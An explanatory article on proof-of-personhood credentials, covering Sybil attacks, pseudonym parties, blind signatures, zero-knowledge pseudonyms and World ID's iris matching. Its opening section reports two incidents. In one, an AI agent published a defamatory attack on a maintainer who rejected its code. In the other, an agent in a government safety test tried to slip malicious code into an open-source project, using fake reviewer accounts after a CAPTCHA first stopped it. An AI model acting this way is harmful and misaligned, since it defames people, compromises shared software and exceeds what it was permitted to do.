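# Proof-of-personhood credentials: using bodily checks to verify people online

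## Why ask for a human body behind an online account?

Proof of personhood is a family of methods for showing that an online account belongs to one distinct human being. The methods may rely on an iris scan, a government document, attendance at a meeting or the word of other users. In most of them, an organisation (the issuer) checks a person once, at enrolment, and gives them a digital credential. The person can then show that credential to websites and apps (the service providers) without being checked again. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not had one from the same issuer before, but does not reveal who the person is.

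Computer scientists began working on this problem long before current AI systems existed, because one participant in a peer-to-peer network or online vote could pose as many. AI has widened the problem because programs can now write, speak, appear on video and open accounts much as people do. An AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often for hours without supervision) can also run such an account day to day.

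### Two agents on GitHub

In February 2026, an AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month, on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run such an agent on a home computer. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he routinely closed the request because the project accepts new code only when a human who understands it vouches for it. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named him, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and mixed personal information from the web with invented details.

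The agent was open about being an AI. Its post complained that AI agents were unwelcome, and the software blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed to the crab and shrimp emoji in its profile, which suggested it was an OpenClaw agent. Its operator was unknown. Six days later the operator came forward but stayed anonymous. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator claimed to have sent the agent little more than replies of five to ten words, such as an order to respond to people without asking first, and claimed not to have read the attack before it was posted.

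Nobody can verify that, though the GitHub records are consistent with it. Shambaugh found 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack eight hours in. He later estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are only his estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but the account itself offered no way to determine which explanation was right.

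In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set several AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left them access to the real internet. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), one account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters and found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, so the case is evidence that such behaviour is possible but doesn't indicate how common it is.

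The fake reviewer in that test was a sockpuppet, an account that presents itself as a person who does not exist. Humans have run sockpuppets for decades, and companies now run them with AI. *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (DiResta, 2026) cites STOIC, an Israeli firm whose accounts posed as Canadian locals, students and African Americans to post AI-written comments. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, usually through sockpuppets, to gain influence or benefits. Impersonation is posing as a particular real person, as when fraudsters cloned the voices of senior US officials to reach lawmakers.

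The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Limiting each person to one account greatly hinders Sybil attacks. It does much less to stop a single sockpuppet, and almost nothing to stop impersonation, since the fraudster may be a real person with only one account.

None of these terms fits MJ Rathbun well. DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, calls the case an example of "attribution collapse", in which nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person or instead of one. She distinguishes this from "Sybil collapse", in which one human runs a thousand convincing agents and any system that counts people stops working.

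### Five claims that people run together

The question "Is there a human behind this account?" can mean at least five things. It can mean whether a living human is present at the moment of the check, or whether the account belongs to a human, who may be asleep while software runs it. A service that counts votes or reviews needs uniqueness, meaning that the human has no second account there. A bank needs identity, meaning that the human is a particular named person. Someone who receives a message, a payment order or a piece of code may care most about approval, meaning that the human authorised that specific action.

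In the matplotlib case, if the operator told the truth, the account belonged to a human all along. That human was absent for much of the 59 hours, probably did not approve the attack, and remains unnamed. Nobody knows whether the same person ran other agents. A rule that every account must belong to a human would have allowed MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib's own rule was stricter and came closer to requiring human approval, since it called for a person who could show that they understood the particular change.

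Proving one claim also does not necessarily prove the others. Proof of identity can establish uniqueness if the service allows one account per named person and the names are genuine. But a forum can also hold each person to one account without learning anyone's name. The case for personhood credentials rests on this ability to establish uniqueness without identity. Proof of presence holds only at the moment of the check, so a camera check on Monday is no evidence of who, or what, is typing on Tuesday.

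### How the older checks stopped working

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024), the paper that set out the credential, sorted the existing defences into five groups and gave the main weaknesses of each. Its list is best read as history. The table below adds a middle column showing which of the five claims a pass could support even when the check works as intended.

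| Check | What a pass supports at best | Main deficit in Adler and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs and other behavioural filters | Presence, for a moment | Not robust to highly capable AI |
| Payment cards and paid subscriptions | Control of a means of payment; weak evidence that a human owns the account | Not inclusive |
| Detection of AI-made content | None of the five | Not robust to highly capable AI |
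| Selfie with an identity document, live video call | Presence and identity; uniqueness if the service compares records | Not robust to highly capable AI, not private |
| Phone numbers, email addresses, hardware keys | Control of a number, mailbox or device | Not scarce |

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that many sites put in front of a sign-up form, began as distorted letters that people could read but programs could not. Sites later adopted the "I'm not a robot" box, which scored mouse movements in the background, and then systems that scored visitors without showing them anything. All of these depend on differences in ability or behaviour between people and machines, and those differences have been shrinking. In a 2024 paper, Adler and colleagues listed solving CAPTCHAs among the things AI could already do. DiResta repeated the point about "many" CAPTCHAs in a 2026 essay, but she was a co-author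 of the 2024 paper and gave no success rates.

The AISI incident is a small piece of independent evidence that in July 2026 a CAPTCHA could still delay a very capable model. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a sign-up CAPTCHA stopped the agent at first, but the agent still obtained its accounts. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not limit each person to one account, because one person can solve fifty in a row or pay others to do it.

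Checks on documents and faces go further and try to identify a named person, but their failures are more worrying. Typically, the user uploads a selfie while holding a driver's licence. Adler and colleagues reported that AI tools could produce a realistic picture of any person holding a supposed licence, and that criminals could also buy photographs of real people holding their passports. A service can pay for a better check against official American records, but the one they describe did not offer a comparison with the photograph on file. DiResta writes that by 2026 image generators were producing photorealistic identity documents and live filters let callers appear as someone else. A fake video conference had already cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.5 million. Neither source measures how often a forged selfie or document passes a commercial check.

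Payment and phone checks make accounts cost something, but they don't test whether the user is human. Elon Musk cited the cost to bot operators as one reason for paid subscriptions on Twitter. But a monthly fee is hardest on people with little money, and operators will pay it if their fraud earns more than the fee. Operators can also use virtual cards to get around credit card requirements and virtual phone numbers to get around text-message checks, and email addresses are nearly free.

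Detecting AI-made content has a different problem, which is that it doesn't show whether a real person runs the account. Watermarks (hidden signals in a model's output) can help identify a machine-made picture or text, but an adversary can alter the output or, with some open-source models, delete the watermarking step before running the program. Even a perfect detector would miss the army of AI-run accounts that Adler and colleagues imagine, which only repost what real people have written. These accounts post no AI-made content, but they would still deceive anyone who judges a post's popularity by its reposts.

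These defences had gaps long before 2024, yet the internet remained usable. Adler and colleagues attribute this partly to the human labour that deception used to require. Somebody had to write the posts, keep the personas consistent and come back after each ban, which limited the scale and quality of an attack. AI removes much of that work. Adler and colleagues also stress that the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling, and that openly released models make it available to people whom no company monitors. A barrier that is cheap to get past may therefore be good enough against an attacker who has to pay workers, but nearly useless against one who pays for computing time instead.

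### The Sybil problem

Remote checks also struggle for a deeper reason, which John Douceur of Microsoft Research worked out for computers in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considers a program that deals with unknown machines over a network and must determine whether two of them are really separate. He distinguishes the entity, the actual party at the far end, from the identity, the name under which it appears. Without direct physical knowledge of the other party, the program can observe only identities, which Douceur calls "informational abstractions".

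The program can still demand proof of resources. One way is to use a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. The program might pick a random number *y* and require each identity to find numbers *x* and *z* such that hashing *x*, *y* and *z* joined together gives a result ending in *n* zeros in binary. The search takes time proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, but checking an answer takes a single step. An entity with two identities must do twice the work in the same time.

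Douceur's results show that such puzzles do little to limit fake identities. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can hold ρ identities (rounded down). If the puzzle must be easy enough for an old telephone, a data centre can pass as a great many old telephones. The system must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, using a new name each time, and create an unlimited number of identities.

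Vouching does not stop one person from obtaining multiple identities. If a newcomer needs *q* accepted members to vouch for them, *q* colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they like. Even an attacker with minimal resources can approach separate groups of *q* honest members at different times and get a new identity from each group.

The proof is about machines, but it applies fairly well to people. A CAPTCHA is a resource test in which the resource is human attention. When only humans could pass, an attacker's ρ was roughly the number of people he could hire, but once a model can pass, ρ depends on his computing budget. CAPTCHAs also fail the requirement of simultaneous testing, because users take them whenever they sign up.

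Douceur proposes a trusted central authority that certifies one identity per entity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification was the most commonly cited remedy in the literature, but noted that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure each entity gets exactly one identity. This is hard to ensure for machines, but for people there is an old method, which is to meet them in person. Douceur notes in his review of related work that schemes for establishing human identities online generally depend on some direct interaction in the physical world.

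### One body, one place, one token

Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss turned that answer into a procedure in 2008, which they called a pseudonym party. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) describes how one would run. People gather at an announced place and time, and each leaves with exactly one anonymous digital token, valid until the next gathering, which might be a week or a year away. Nobody shows a passport or gives a name. The scheme relies on each person having one body, which can be in only one place at a time.

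With a few dozen people, the procedure is informal. Everyone displays a code on a phone, and an organiser scans the codes and sends round the list. Those present check that its length matches the number of people in the room before they sign it as witnesses. With hundreds, there are too many people to count by eye, so everyone enters a lobby before a deadline and the doors close. People then leave one at a time through a single exit, where the organiser scans one code each and anyone may film. For thousands, Ford proposes crowd barriers, several lines in parallel and guards who keep people from slipping back in. Groups in different cities must hold their events at the same time so that nobody can travel between them and collect two tokens.

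This meets Douceur's demand for simultaneous testing, with a resource that hardly varies between rich and poor, so ρ is one for everybody. Of the five claims, a token establishes presence at the event and uniqueness for the period, and it does not involve identity. Ford regards leaving identity out as a matter of principle. Names, documents and wealth divide people, and someone can lose, steal or buy the proofs of them. A person who has lost every paper and device can still go to the next party and start again.

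Attending in person is inconvenient, and people who cannot come at the set time get nothing unless the organisers make some provision for them. A dishonest organiser in a distant city might also invent attendees, which is why Ford wants so many cameras and witnesses. He still concluded in 2020 that linked pseudonym parties were the only plausible way to be inclusive, equal, secure and private at once. He rejected biometric enrolment (recognition by fingerprint, face or iris) because of its risks to privacy and its record of excluding people. Others have since weighed convenience differently and built systems that use biometrics.

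### What AI cannot do, for now

Adler and colleagues start from two limits of AI systems, which cannot convincingly pass as people offline and cannot break state-of-the-art cryptography. A website can observe only data from afar, such as text, clicks, pictures, or a voice or face on a screen, and AI systems can generate such data. They therefore propose that part of the check require more than a stream of data, for instance by having the person appear at an office or present a physical document. The issuer then signs a credential that the person can use online, and even a program that could imitate any human conversation could not forge the signature. The service provider checks whether a body or a document passed inspection earlier, instead of judging how the user behaves.

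The offline half of the premise is an observation about present machines, and Ford hedged his version with "at present". It also weakens when an issuer replaces the visit with a remote video check, because the issuer then receives only data about the body. The cryptographic half rests on mathematical problems that nobody, human or AI, knows how to solve efficiently. This is a strong reason to trust the mathematics, but not the phone that stores the key or the clerk who approves the application.

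Even if both halves hold, they show only that a human turned up. The same human could turn up twice, so the issuer also needs a way to check uniqueness, such as a locked lobby, a register of citizens or a database of irises. Showing that the person approved the account's actions is harder still, because enrolment happens once and the actions come later. MJ Rathbun's operator is presumably human, and could have enrolled in person, received one credential honestly and left the agent to run the account.

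## How does a personhood credential work?

If GitHub had required personhood credentials, MJ Rathbun's operator would have found it much harder to pass off fifty agents as fifty people, and GitHub still wouldn't have needed the operator's name. The proposal by Adler and colleagues, which they revised in January 2025, tries to limit how many people one person can pose as while keeping that person anonymous.

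Each issuer gives a person only one credential. Checking uniqueness at enrolment doesn't stop someone from buying or stealing a credential later. The issuer must also make credentials expire, or periodically re-authenticate holders by checking that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled.

The anonymity comes from what the paper calls unlinkable pseudonymity. A holder has a different pseudonym at each service, a code that stays the same every time they use that service. Nobody can match these codes to trace a holder from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The issuer stores as little information as it can linking a named person to a credential. A service provider learns only that a visitor holds a valid credential and, with the visitor's permission, that they have not used it there before.

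That last condition is much stricter than what most digital identity systems offer. Estonia's national ID card also uses cryptography, and people sign contracts with it online, but it is not designed to conceal which cardholder signed. Under Adler and colleagues' rules, a government that issued the credentials and then seized a forum's database should still be unable to tell from the credentials which citizen wrote a post.

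### Signing without looking

The cryptography behind this dates from the 1980s, when David Chaum, an American cryptographer, worked out how an issuer could sign something without seeing it. He applied the idea to electronic payments.

In the RSA signature scheme, the issuer publishes a large number *N* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a matching exponent *d* secret. Its signature on a number *m* is *m*ᵈ, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m* back. For a blind signature, the holder picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ, which looks random. The issuer signs that and returns (*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ, which equals *m*ᵈ × *r*. The holder divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. (Real systems first hash and pad *m* to prevent forgeries.)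 The issuer knows it signed something for a person it had checked, but if *m* later turns up at a website, the issuer cannot tell whose it is.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) traces blind signatures from Chaum's payments to Privacy Pass, a web standard that Cloudflare and Apple have deployed to spare people CAPTCHAs. Privacy Pass issuers confirm that a puzzle was solved or a device is genuine, but not that the user is a person. Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes adding an issuer that checks a person's EU identity wallet and then blind-signs a fixed number of tokens for each period. A site that receives a token learns that some person is behind the visit.

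Such tokens protect privacy very well, but they make it hard for a forum to keep order. Each token is a fresh random number, so a forum that receives two of them cannot tell whether they came from one person or two. It can end a troublemaker's session, but it cannot recognise that person when they return with another token.

Chaum's anonymous credentials deal with this by giving the holder several pseudonyms that nobody can link. The holder can prove to each organisation that the pseudonym it sees belongs to someone with a credential. Microsoft's U-Prove and IBM's Idemix later turned anonymous credentials into working software. Proposed uses now go well beyond payments. *Privacy-Preserving Epidemiological Modeling on Mobile Graphs* (2022) suggests using anonymous credentials, perhaps tied to a passport, to stop a snoop from joining a disease-modelling network as many different phones.

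### A forum and a shop

Suppose Mira enrols with an issuer. Her phone generates a long random number *s*, which stays on the phone. It then computes a commitment to *s*, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. In the simplest version this is hash(*s*), using the same kind of one-way function as Douceur's puzzles. The issuer checks Mira, then either adds the commitment to its list of valid credentials or signs the commitment and lets the phone keep the signature. Adler and colleagues sketch the list version with a pair of keys, where the private key takes the place of *s* and the issuer lists the public key.

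Mira then signs up at a forum that allows one account per person. Her phone computes her pseudonym there:

*P* = hash(*s*, "forum")

It sends *P* with a proof of the statement "I know a number *s* such that its commitment is on the issuer's list and hash(*s*, "forum") equals *P*." The proof has to show that both conditions hold for the same *s*. Otherwise Mira could pair a genuine credential with a made-up code. The forum checks the proof, confirms that *P* is not among the codes it already has, and opens an account.

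A week later she tries to open a second account. Her secret and the forum's name haven't changed, so her phone produces the same *P* and the forum recognises it. If she tampers with the software to send a different code, the proof fails.

A shop offering one free trial per customer receives a different code from Mira, hash(*s*, "shop"), and can refuse her a second trial in the same way. If the forum and the shop compare their records, they find no code in common, and nobody can compute one code from the other without *s*. The issuer can't compute her codes either, because it has the commitment and perhaps her name, but not *s*.

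All of this depends on *s* being hard to guess. If the secret were a nine-digit tax number, the issuer could hash all billion possibilities with the word "forum" and work out who each user was.

A zero-knowledge proof lets Mira prove something about a number without showing it. She does this by answering a question that she could not reliably answer without the number. Claus Schnorr's scheme from 1989 is a simple example. Mira has a secret *x* and a public key *y* = *g*ˣ, where *g* is a public number and the arithmetic wraps round so that nobody knows how to compute *x* from *y* efficiently.

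1. Mira picks a random number *r* and sends *t* = *g*ʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge *c*.
3. Mira sends *z* = *r* + *cx*.
4. The verifier checks that *g*ᶻ = *t* × *y*ᶜ.

A cheater who guesses *c* in advance can fake one answer. But anyone who can answer two different challenges for the same *t* can subtract one answer from the other and solve for *x*, so a person who answers reliably must know *x*. The verifier learns nothing about *x* because the random *r* masks it. The challenge is new each time, so a recording of an old proof can't be reused.

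Schnorr's proof still reveals *y* to the verifier, so the forum would learn which entry on the list is Mira's. Adler and colleagues mention ring signatures, which prove that some member of a published group signed without revealing which one. They also mention general-purpose proof systems such as zk-SNARKs, which can prove that a whole computation was done correctly, including the search of the list and the hash with the forum's name. These general-purpose systems are fast enough for ordinary use. Porcelli reports that one scheme for wallet credentials proves possession of a signed document in under a second on a phone.

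Adler and colleagues only briefly sketched this part of the design. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, have since formally defined Sybil resistance and unlinkability and given constructions that meet the definitions. That is reason to trust the mathematics of the codes, but websites also receive information besides the codes.

If Mira gives the forum and the shop the same email address, they can match her records without using the credential. Her network address and browser settings may also identify her. The proof hides her only among the other people on the issuer's list, so early users of a small system have little anonymity. If she enrols at 10:02 and a new account appears at 10:03, the timing further narrows down who opened it. Porcelli also describes how a dishonest issuer could sign each person's credential with a different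 key, so that the key identifies the holder. To prevent this, he proposes that the holder's software accept only the key that the issuer has published for everyone.

### Bans, lost phones and second chances

When the forum bans Mira, it closes her account and keeps her code on a blocklist. Her credential still works everywhere else, and neither the issuer nor the shop learns of the ban. If she comes back to the forum under a new name and email address, her phone can only produce the same code, which the forum has blocked.

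But the forum can connect everything Mira does there for as long as she uses the same secret. A designer could limit this by adding the month, so that her code becomes hash(*s*, "forum", "November"). The forum then cannot use the code to connect her November visits with her December ones, but her ban ends with the month. Porcelli's ideal design has the same trade-off because it uses a pseudonym per site and period. Adler and colleagues also point out that a service need not limit each person to one account. It could allow three that it cannot link to each other, because the number only has to be finite.

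A lost phone is harder to handle than a ban. Suppose Mira loses her phone, and *s* with it, and asks the issuer for another credential. Adler and colleagues describe an issuer that protects privacy by recording that someone has used her ID number, but not which credential it gave her. This issuer can see that she has enrolled before, but doesn't know which entry on the list to cancel. If it turns her away, she is locked out of every service that requires its credential. If it adds a second entry, anyone can get two credentials by claiming to have lost a phone.

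If the issuer records which entry is Mira's, it can delete the old entry before adding the new one. It still can't track her across services, because her codes depend on a secret it doesn't have. But her new secret also gives her a new code at every service. She can therefore rejoin the forum if it had banned her, or open a second account there if it hadn't, unless the forum asks its existing members for fresh proofs. So even if an issuer limits everyone to one valid credential at a time, people can still get a new identity each time they replace a lost phone.

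Adler and colleagues acknowledge that quick cancellation makes a credential less worth stealing, because the thief can't use it for long, but that making cancellation and reissue too easy undermines the limit of one credential per person.

The EU's identity wallet already has a version of this problem. Its current specification requires the wallet to let a user hold several pseudonyms at one service and delete them. In a discussion of the design that Porcelli cites, the EU concedes that nobody can enforce a limit while a user can delete one pseudonym and get another. Porcelli's proposal caps the tokens an issuer gives to each pseudonym, so for now a person can get another batch by showing the wallet again under a new pseudonym.

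If Mira backs up *s*, for instance with recovery codes or a hardware token, she can restore the same secret on her new phone, and with it the same codes and bans. But she can also type the secret into someone else's phone, which matters once people start renting out credentials.

Other designs tie the secret more closely to the person. Crites, Kiayias and Sarencheh (2024) proposed a signature scheme that allows each user at most one pseudonym per context. The later version, *SyRA* (2025), has a distributed issuer turn an existing identifier, even an easily guessed one, into a unique cryptographic key. If the same identifier always leads to the same key, Mira could lose her phone and still recover her key. But an organization able to regenerate her key could also compute her pseudonyms, which is a good reason to divide the job among several. *LinkDID* (2023) instead lets the legitimate owner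 of a lasting identifier replace the keys attached to it.

Revocation is simple when the issuer keeps a list of valid credentials. The issuer deletes an entry and the holder's next proof fails, though accounts that are already open keep working until a service asks for proof again. When the issuer signs credentials instead, the signature stays on the holder's phone and remains valid, so services need a list of cancelled credentials or a short expiry date. Porcelli chooses expiry. The issuer changes its signing key at the end of each period, which invalidates every token signed with the old key, so a thief can use a stolen token only until the period ends. Adler and colleagues favor short lifetimes for the same reason, and because an issuer that can wait for a lost credential to expire needs to store less about its holder. Renewal has to preserve the holder's secret, though, or services' blocklists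 will no longer recognize the people on them.

### Several issuers, one credential each

So far Mira has had one issuer. Adler and colleagues argue that having only one would be a mistake. People who object to its method, or have no reason to trust it, would have to use it anyway or go without a credential, and the issuer would gain a great deal of power. Losing a credential would also be more serious, because people couldn't get one elsewhere. The issuer would therefore probably keep more information about its holders, so that it could cancel the right credential when someone asked for a replacement.

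They also reject the opposite arrangement, letting anyone collect as many credentials as they like. This is good for privacy, because the issuer needs to know only that an applicant is human, not whether it has seen them before. But a forum could no longer enforce per-person limits, and a banned user could return with another credential.

Adler and colleagues propose what they call bounded credentials. Several issuers each give a person one credential, and each service decides which issuers to accept. A forum that accepts three issuers may get three accounts from the same person. They admit that this is not ideal but think it far better than a hundred accounts.

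Porcelli writes the bound out for his own tokens. If a site accepts issuers 1 to *n*, and issuer *i* gives each person *k*ᵢ tokens in a period, then the number of distinct visitors a person can pose as on that site is at most

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ

If each issuer gives a person only one credential, every *k* is 1 and the sum is the number of issuers. The inequality holds only if every accepted issuer is honest and each person has one pseudonym at each issuer. If one issuer signs credentials without checking, the limit fails at every site that accepts that issuer, until the site stops accepting it. Adding issuers therefore gives people more choice, but it also gives an attacker more issuers to search for a weak one.

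A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers whose members are mostly different people, such as two states that each require residence. Two issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with the other. But people may have picked one issuer to avoid dealing with another, and Adler and colleagues leave open when such cooperation would be acceptable.

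The argument for bounded credentials is strongest where a few extra accounts do little harm. A forum can tolerate a spammer with three accounts, but an online vote could be skewed if some people collected three credentials and voted three times. Organisers would be tempted to accept credentials from only one issuer, which would bring back the concentration of power that the proposal was meant to avoid.

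### What the issuer checks

The evidence that Mira exists comes from the issuer's check at enrolment, not from the cryptography. The method the issuer uses, which Adler and colleagues call the root of trust, therefore matters a great deal. They discuss government documents, biometrics and social vouching.

States have already done much of the work of giving each person one government document, so another organization, such as a charity, could issue credentials to passport holders. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, which a phone can read and a forger cannot easily imitate. If a card has no such chip, the issuer often has to rely on a photograph or video of it, which AI can fake. Some documents are also harder to collect than others, so a credential based on a passport is better evidence of a distinct person than one based on a library card.

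Biometric systems compare a measurement of the applicant's body with those of everyone already enrolled, so they can look for duplicates directly. Nearly everyone also has a body feature that can be measured. But the issuer has to trust the measuring device and handle data that people cannot change if it leaks. World ID, which the next section describes, uses the iris.

Social vouching systems start with some trusted members and admit newcomers whom existing members vouch for. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, reviewed such systems as an answer to the problem that, with government documents, somebody has to verify the verifier. In one of them, Proof of Humanity, an applicant uploads a video and an existing member vouches for it. During a waiting period, others can object that the applicant isn't human or has already joined. Proof of Humanity had about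 17,000 members in 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes an extension that lets members prove in zero knowledge that they belong.

Vouching is good evidence that a person exists but, for the reason Douceur gave, weak evidence that they have joined only once. Designers have responded by mixing methods. *De-SyRIS* (Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani, 2026) combines an analysis of who knows whom with checks in which members verify each other's faces. Choudhuri and colleagues rely on trusted issuers to establish uniqueness and use statements from other people mainly as evidence of reputation and real-world contact. That seems a better use of vouching, because an acquaintance can know how Mira behaves without knowing what else she has signed up for.

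Adler and colleagues do not choose among these methods or endorse a particular system. They say that a personhood credential need not involve biometrics, and report that they disagree among themselves about the best root of trust. They also state explicitly that they do not endorse World ID, which matters because the paper's lead authors included researchers at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed World ID.

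The bodily check happens earlier, and less often, than the phrase "proof of personhood" suggests. Adler and colleagues want the evidence at enrolment to depend on something that happened in the physical world, but it need not have happened in front of the credential's issuer. A passport is enough, because its holder at some point completed the in-person steps needed to get one. Mira could have applied for her passport in person in 2021 and enrolled from home in 2026 without ever meeting the credential's issuer.

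Re-authentication need not involve the body either, if continued possession of the passport counts. Some designers want to bring the bodily check back at this stage, and *BioBind* (2026) describes draft World ID specifications that match the user's face again and bind the result to the credential. In the basic scheme, though, the forum receives a proof that someone or something has access to *s*. Porcelli acknowledges that a program spending a person's tokens in his scheme looks exactly like that person. He considers this a feature, since people may want software to browse for them. The program is still subject to that person's limit.

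### British Columbia's Person Credential

Adler and colleagues pointed to the Canadian province of British Columbia as a government already issuing something similar. The comparison shows how much of the design an ordinary identity programme supplies and which part is missing.

The Government of British Columbia's technical documentation, *Person* (2023), describes a digital credential that is stored in a phone app called BC Wallet and draws on the province's BC Services Card. The card relies on a bodily check in which adults show photo ID and the provincial insurer photographs them when they present their documents. *British Columbia*, a summary by the Canadian digital-identity council DIACC, lists remote checks and video interviews as alternatives to an in-person visit.

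The province allows one active credential per person. Issuing a new one automatically revokes the old one, and staff can cancel a credential when someone calls to report a lost phone. They can do this because the province knows who each person is. Making credentials recoverable conflicts with storing less information about people, and the province chose to store the information. The credentials don't expire, and the province relies on revocation instead.

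According to the province's *Person credential* page, the government does not know when, where or how people use the credential, except with government services. Holders can disclose some details and withhold others, according to its *Person Ecosystem* page. But the credential exists to prove identity. Its fields cover name, date of birth, address, photograph and expiry date, and none of them is a service-specific pseudonym. A forum could recognise Mira's second sign-up by asking for her name and birth date, but it would then know who she was. If it asked for as little as possible, it would have no code by which to recognise her. The documentation therefore describes something close to the credential limit, but not the mechanism that lets a service enforce it anonymously.

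The pilot began with lawyers, and CTV News reported in *B.C. leads Canada in race to protect citizen's personal information* that a small number of family duty counsel were testing the wallet. In April 2024, only select pilot projects still accepted it, according to the government's *Get your Person credential* page. By late October 2026, the province was moving the wallet's functions into its BC Services Card app and encouraging users to switch, according to the Government of British Columbia's *BC Wallet* page.

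## How does World ID turn an iris scan into a credential?

The strongest version of World ID requires no name or document, and it compares people's irises to stop anyone from enrolling twice. British Columbia, by contrast, records who each holder is, but its credential gives a forum no way to detect repeat sign-ups while keeping users anonymous. World, formerly Worldcoin, is the project behind World ID. Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded, develops the technology.

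### At the Orb

Suppose Mira wants a World ID. She installs World's app and visits an Orb, a camera-equipped sphere that World built to scan irises. The Orb photographs her face and both eyes. It also runs a liveness check, which should fail if the cameras face a photograph, a screen or a mask.

Software in the Orb then turns each iris picture into an iris code. It finds the coloured ring around the pupil, unrolls the ring into a rectangle and measures the pattern of light and dark at many points. Each measurement becomes a few bits. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers from the Worldcoin Foundation and two cryptography firms, gives the length of World's codes as 12,800 bits, or about 1.6 kilobytes. Eyelashes and eyelids hide part of most irises, so each code comes with a mask, a second string of bits that marks which parts of the code to ignore.

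The Orb splits the code into pieces and sends them to several organisations, which together compare it with the codes of everyone who enrolled before. If they find no match, they add Mira's code to the database and her credential becomes valid. If they find a match, either she has already enrolled or her code has been mistakenly matched to someone else's.

Under what World calls Personal Custody, the Orb encrypts the pictures, sends them to Mira's phone and deletes its own copy. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) announced that this would replace Data Custody, an option under which users let the project store their pictures. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the vendor's claim that World and Tools for Humanity never have access to the images.

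Personal Custody covers the pictures but not the iris code. Even if Mira deletes the pictures from her phone, the database will still hold the pieces of her code, because the uniqueness check needs them whenever somebody new enrols. She also has to trust that the Orb deletes the data it is supposed to delete, since she cannot inspect the device when she uses it.

### Comparing two irises

Two pictures of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the light, the angle and the position of the eyelids change. The software therefore compares two codes by the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance.

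In a simplified example with only eight bits, the codes 10110010 and 11100110 differ in the second, fourth and sixth places, so their distance is 3/8, or 0.375. If an eyelash covers the sixth place in one of the pictures, the mask removes that place from the count. Two of the remaining seven bits then differ, and the distance falls to 2/7, or about 0.29.

For two unrelated eyes, each pair of bits is about as likely to differ as to agree, so the distance should be close to 0.5. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* (2023) compared all 1,357,128 possible pairs of codes in a West African database and found an average distance close to 0.5. The paper puts the limit for a match at about 0.3, below which two codes are extremely unlikely to come from different eyes.

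The chance that two strangers' codes will match depends on how many of the bits are independent. Neighbouring points on an iris tend to look alike, so a code of 12,800 bits contains far fewer than 12,800 independent ones. If it had the equivalent of 100 independent bits, two strangers' codes would differ in at most 30% of their bits about once in 25,000 comparisons. With 250, that would happen about once in nine billion. A moderate difference in how much detail a camera captures can therefore change the error rate enormously.

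A tilted head shifts the whole code sideways, which complicates the comparison. World's system deals with this by trying 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code, as Bloemen and colleagues describe, and by checking both eyes. This makes the system less likely to miss someone who has enrolled before, but it also gives two strangers more chances to match by accident.

### One newcomer against everyone else

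When Mira unlocks a phone with her face, the phone compares her with one stored record, so a false match rate of one in a million would be excellent. World compares each newcomer with all 18 million people enrolled. At the same rate, each newcomer would produce about 18 false matches, and almost nobody could join.

Let *n* be the number of people enrolled and *p* the probability that a comparison with any one of them gives a false match. If the comparisons are independent, a newcomer passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of a wrongful refusal is therefore

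1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *n* × *p*

as long as *n* × *p* is small. To keep it under 1%, *p* has to be below 0.01 divided by *n*. The table shows what that requires, and how many different eyes a tester would have to compare with one another to expect even a single false match at that rate. (A set of *N* eyes gives *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs.)

| People enrolled | Highest *p* for a 1% risk of wrongful refusal | Different eyes needed to expect one false match |
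|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 in 100 million | about 10,000 |
| 18 million | 5.6 in 10 billion | about 60,000 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | about 1.3 million |

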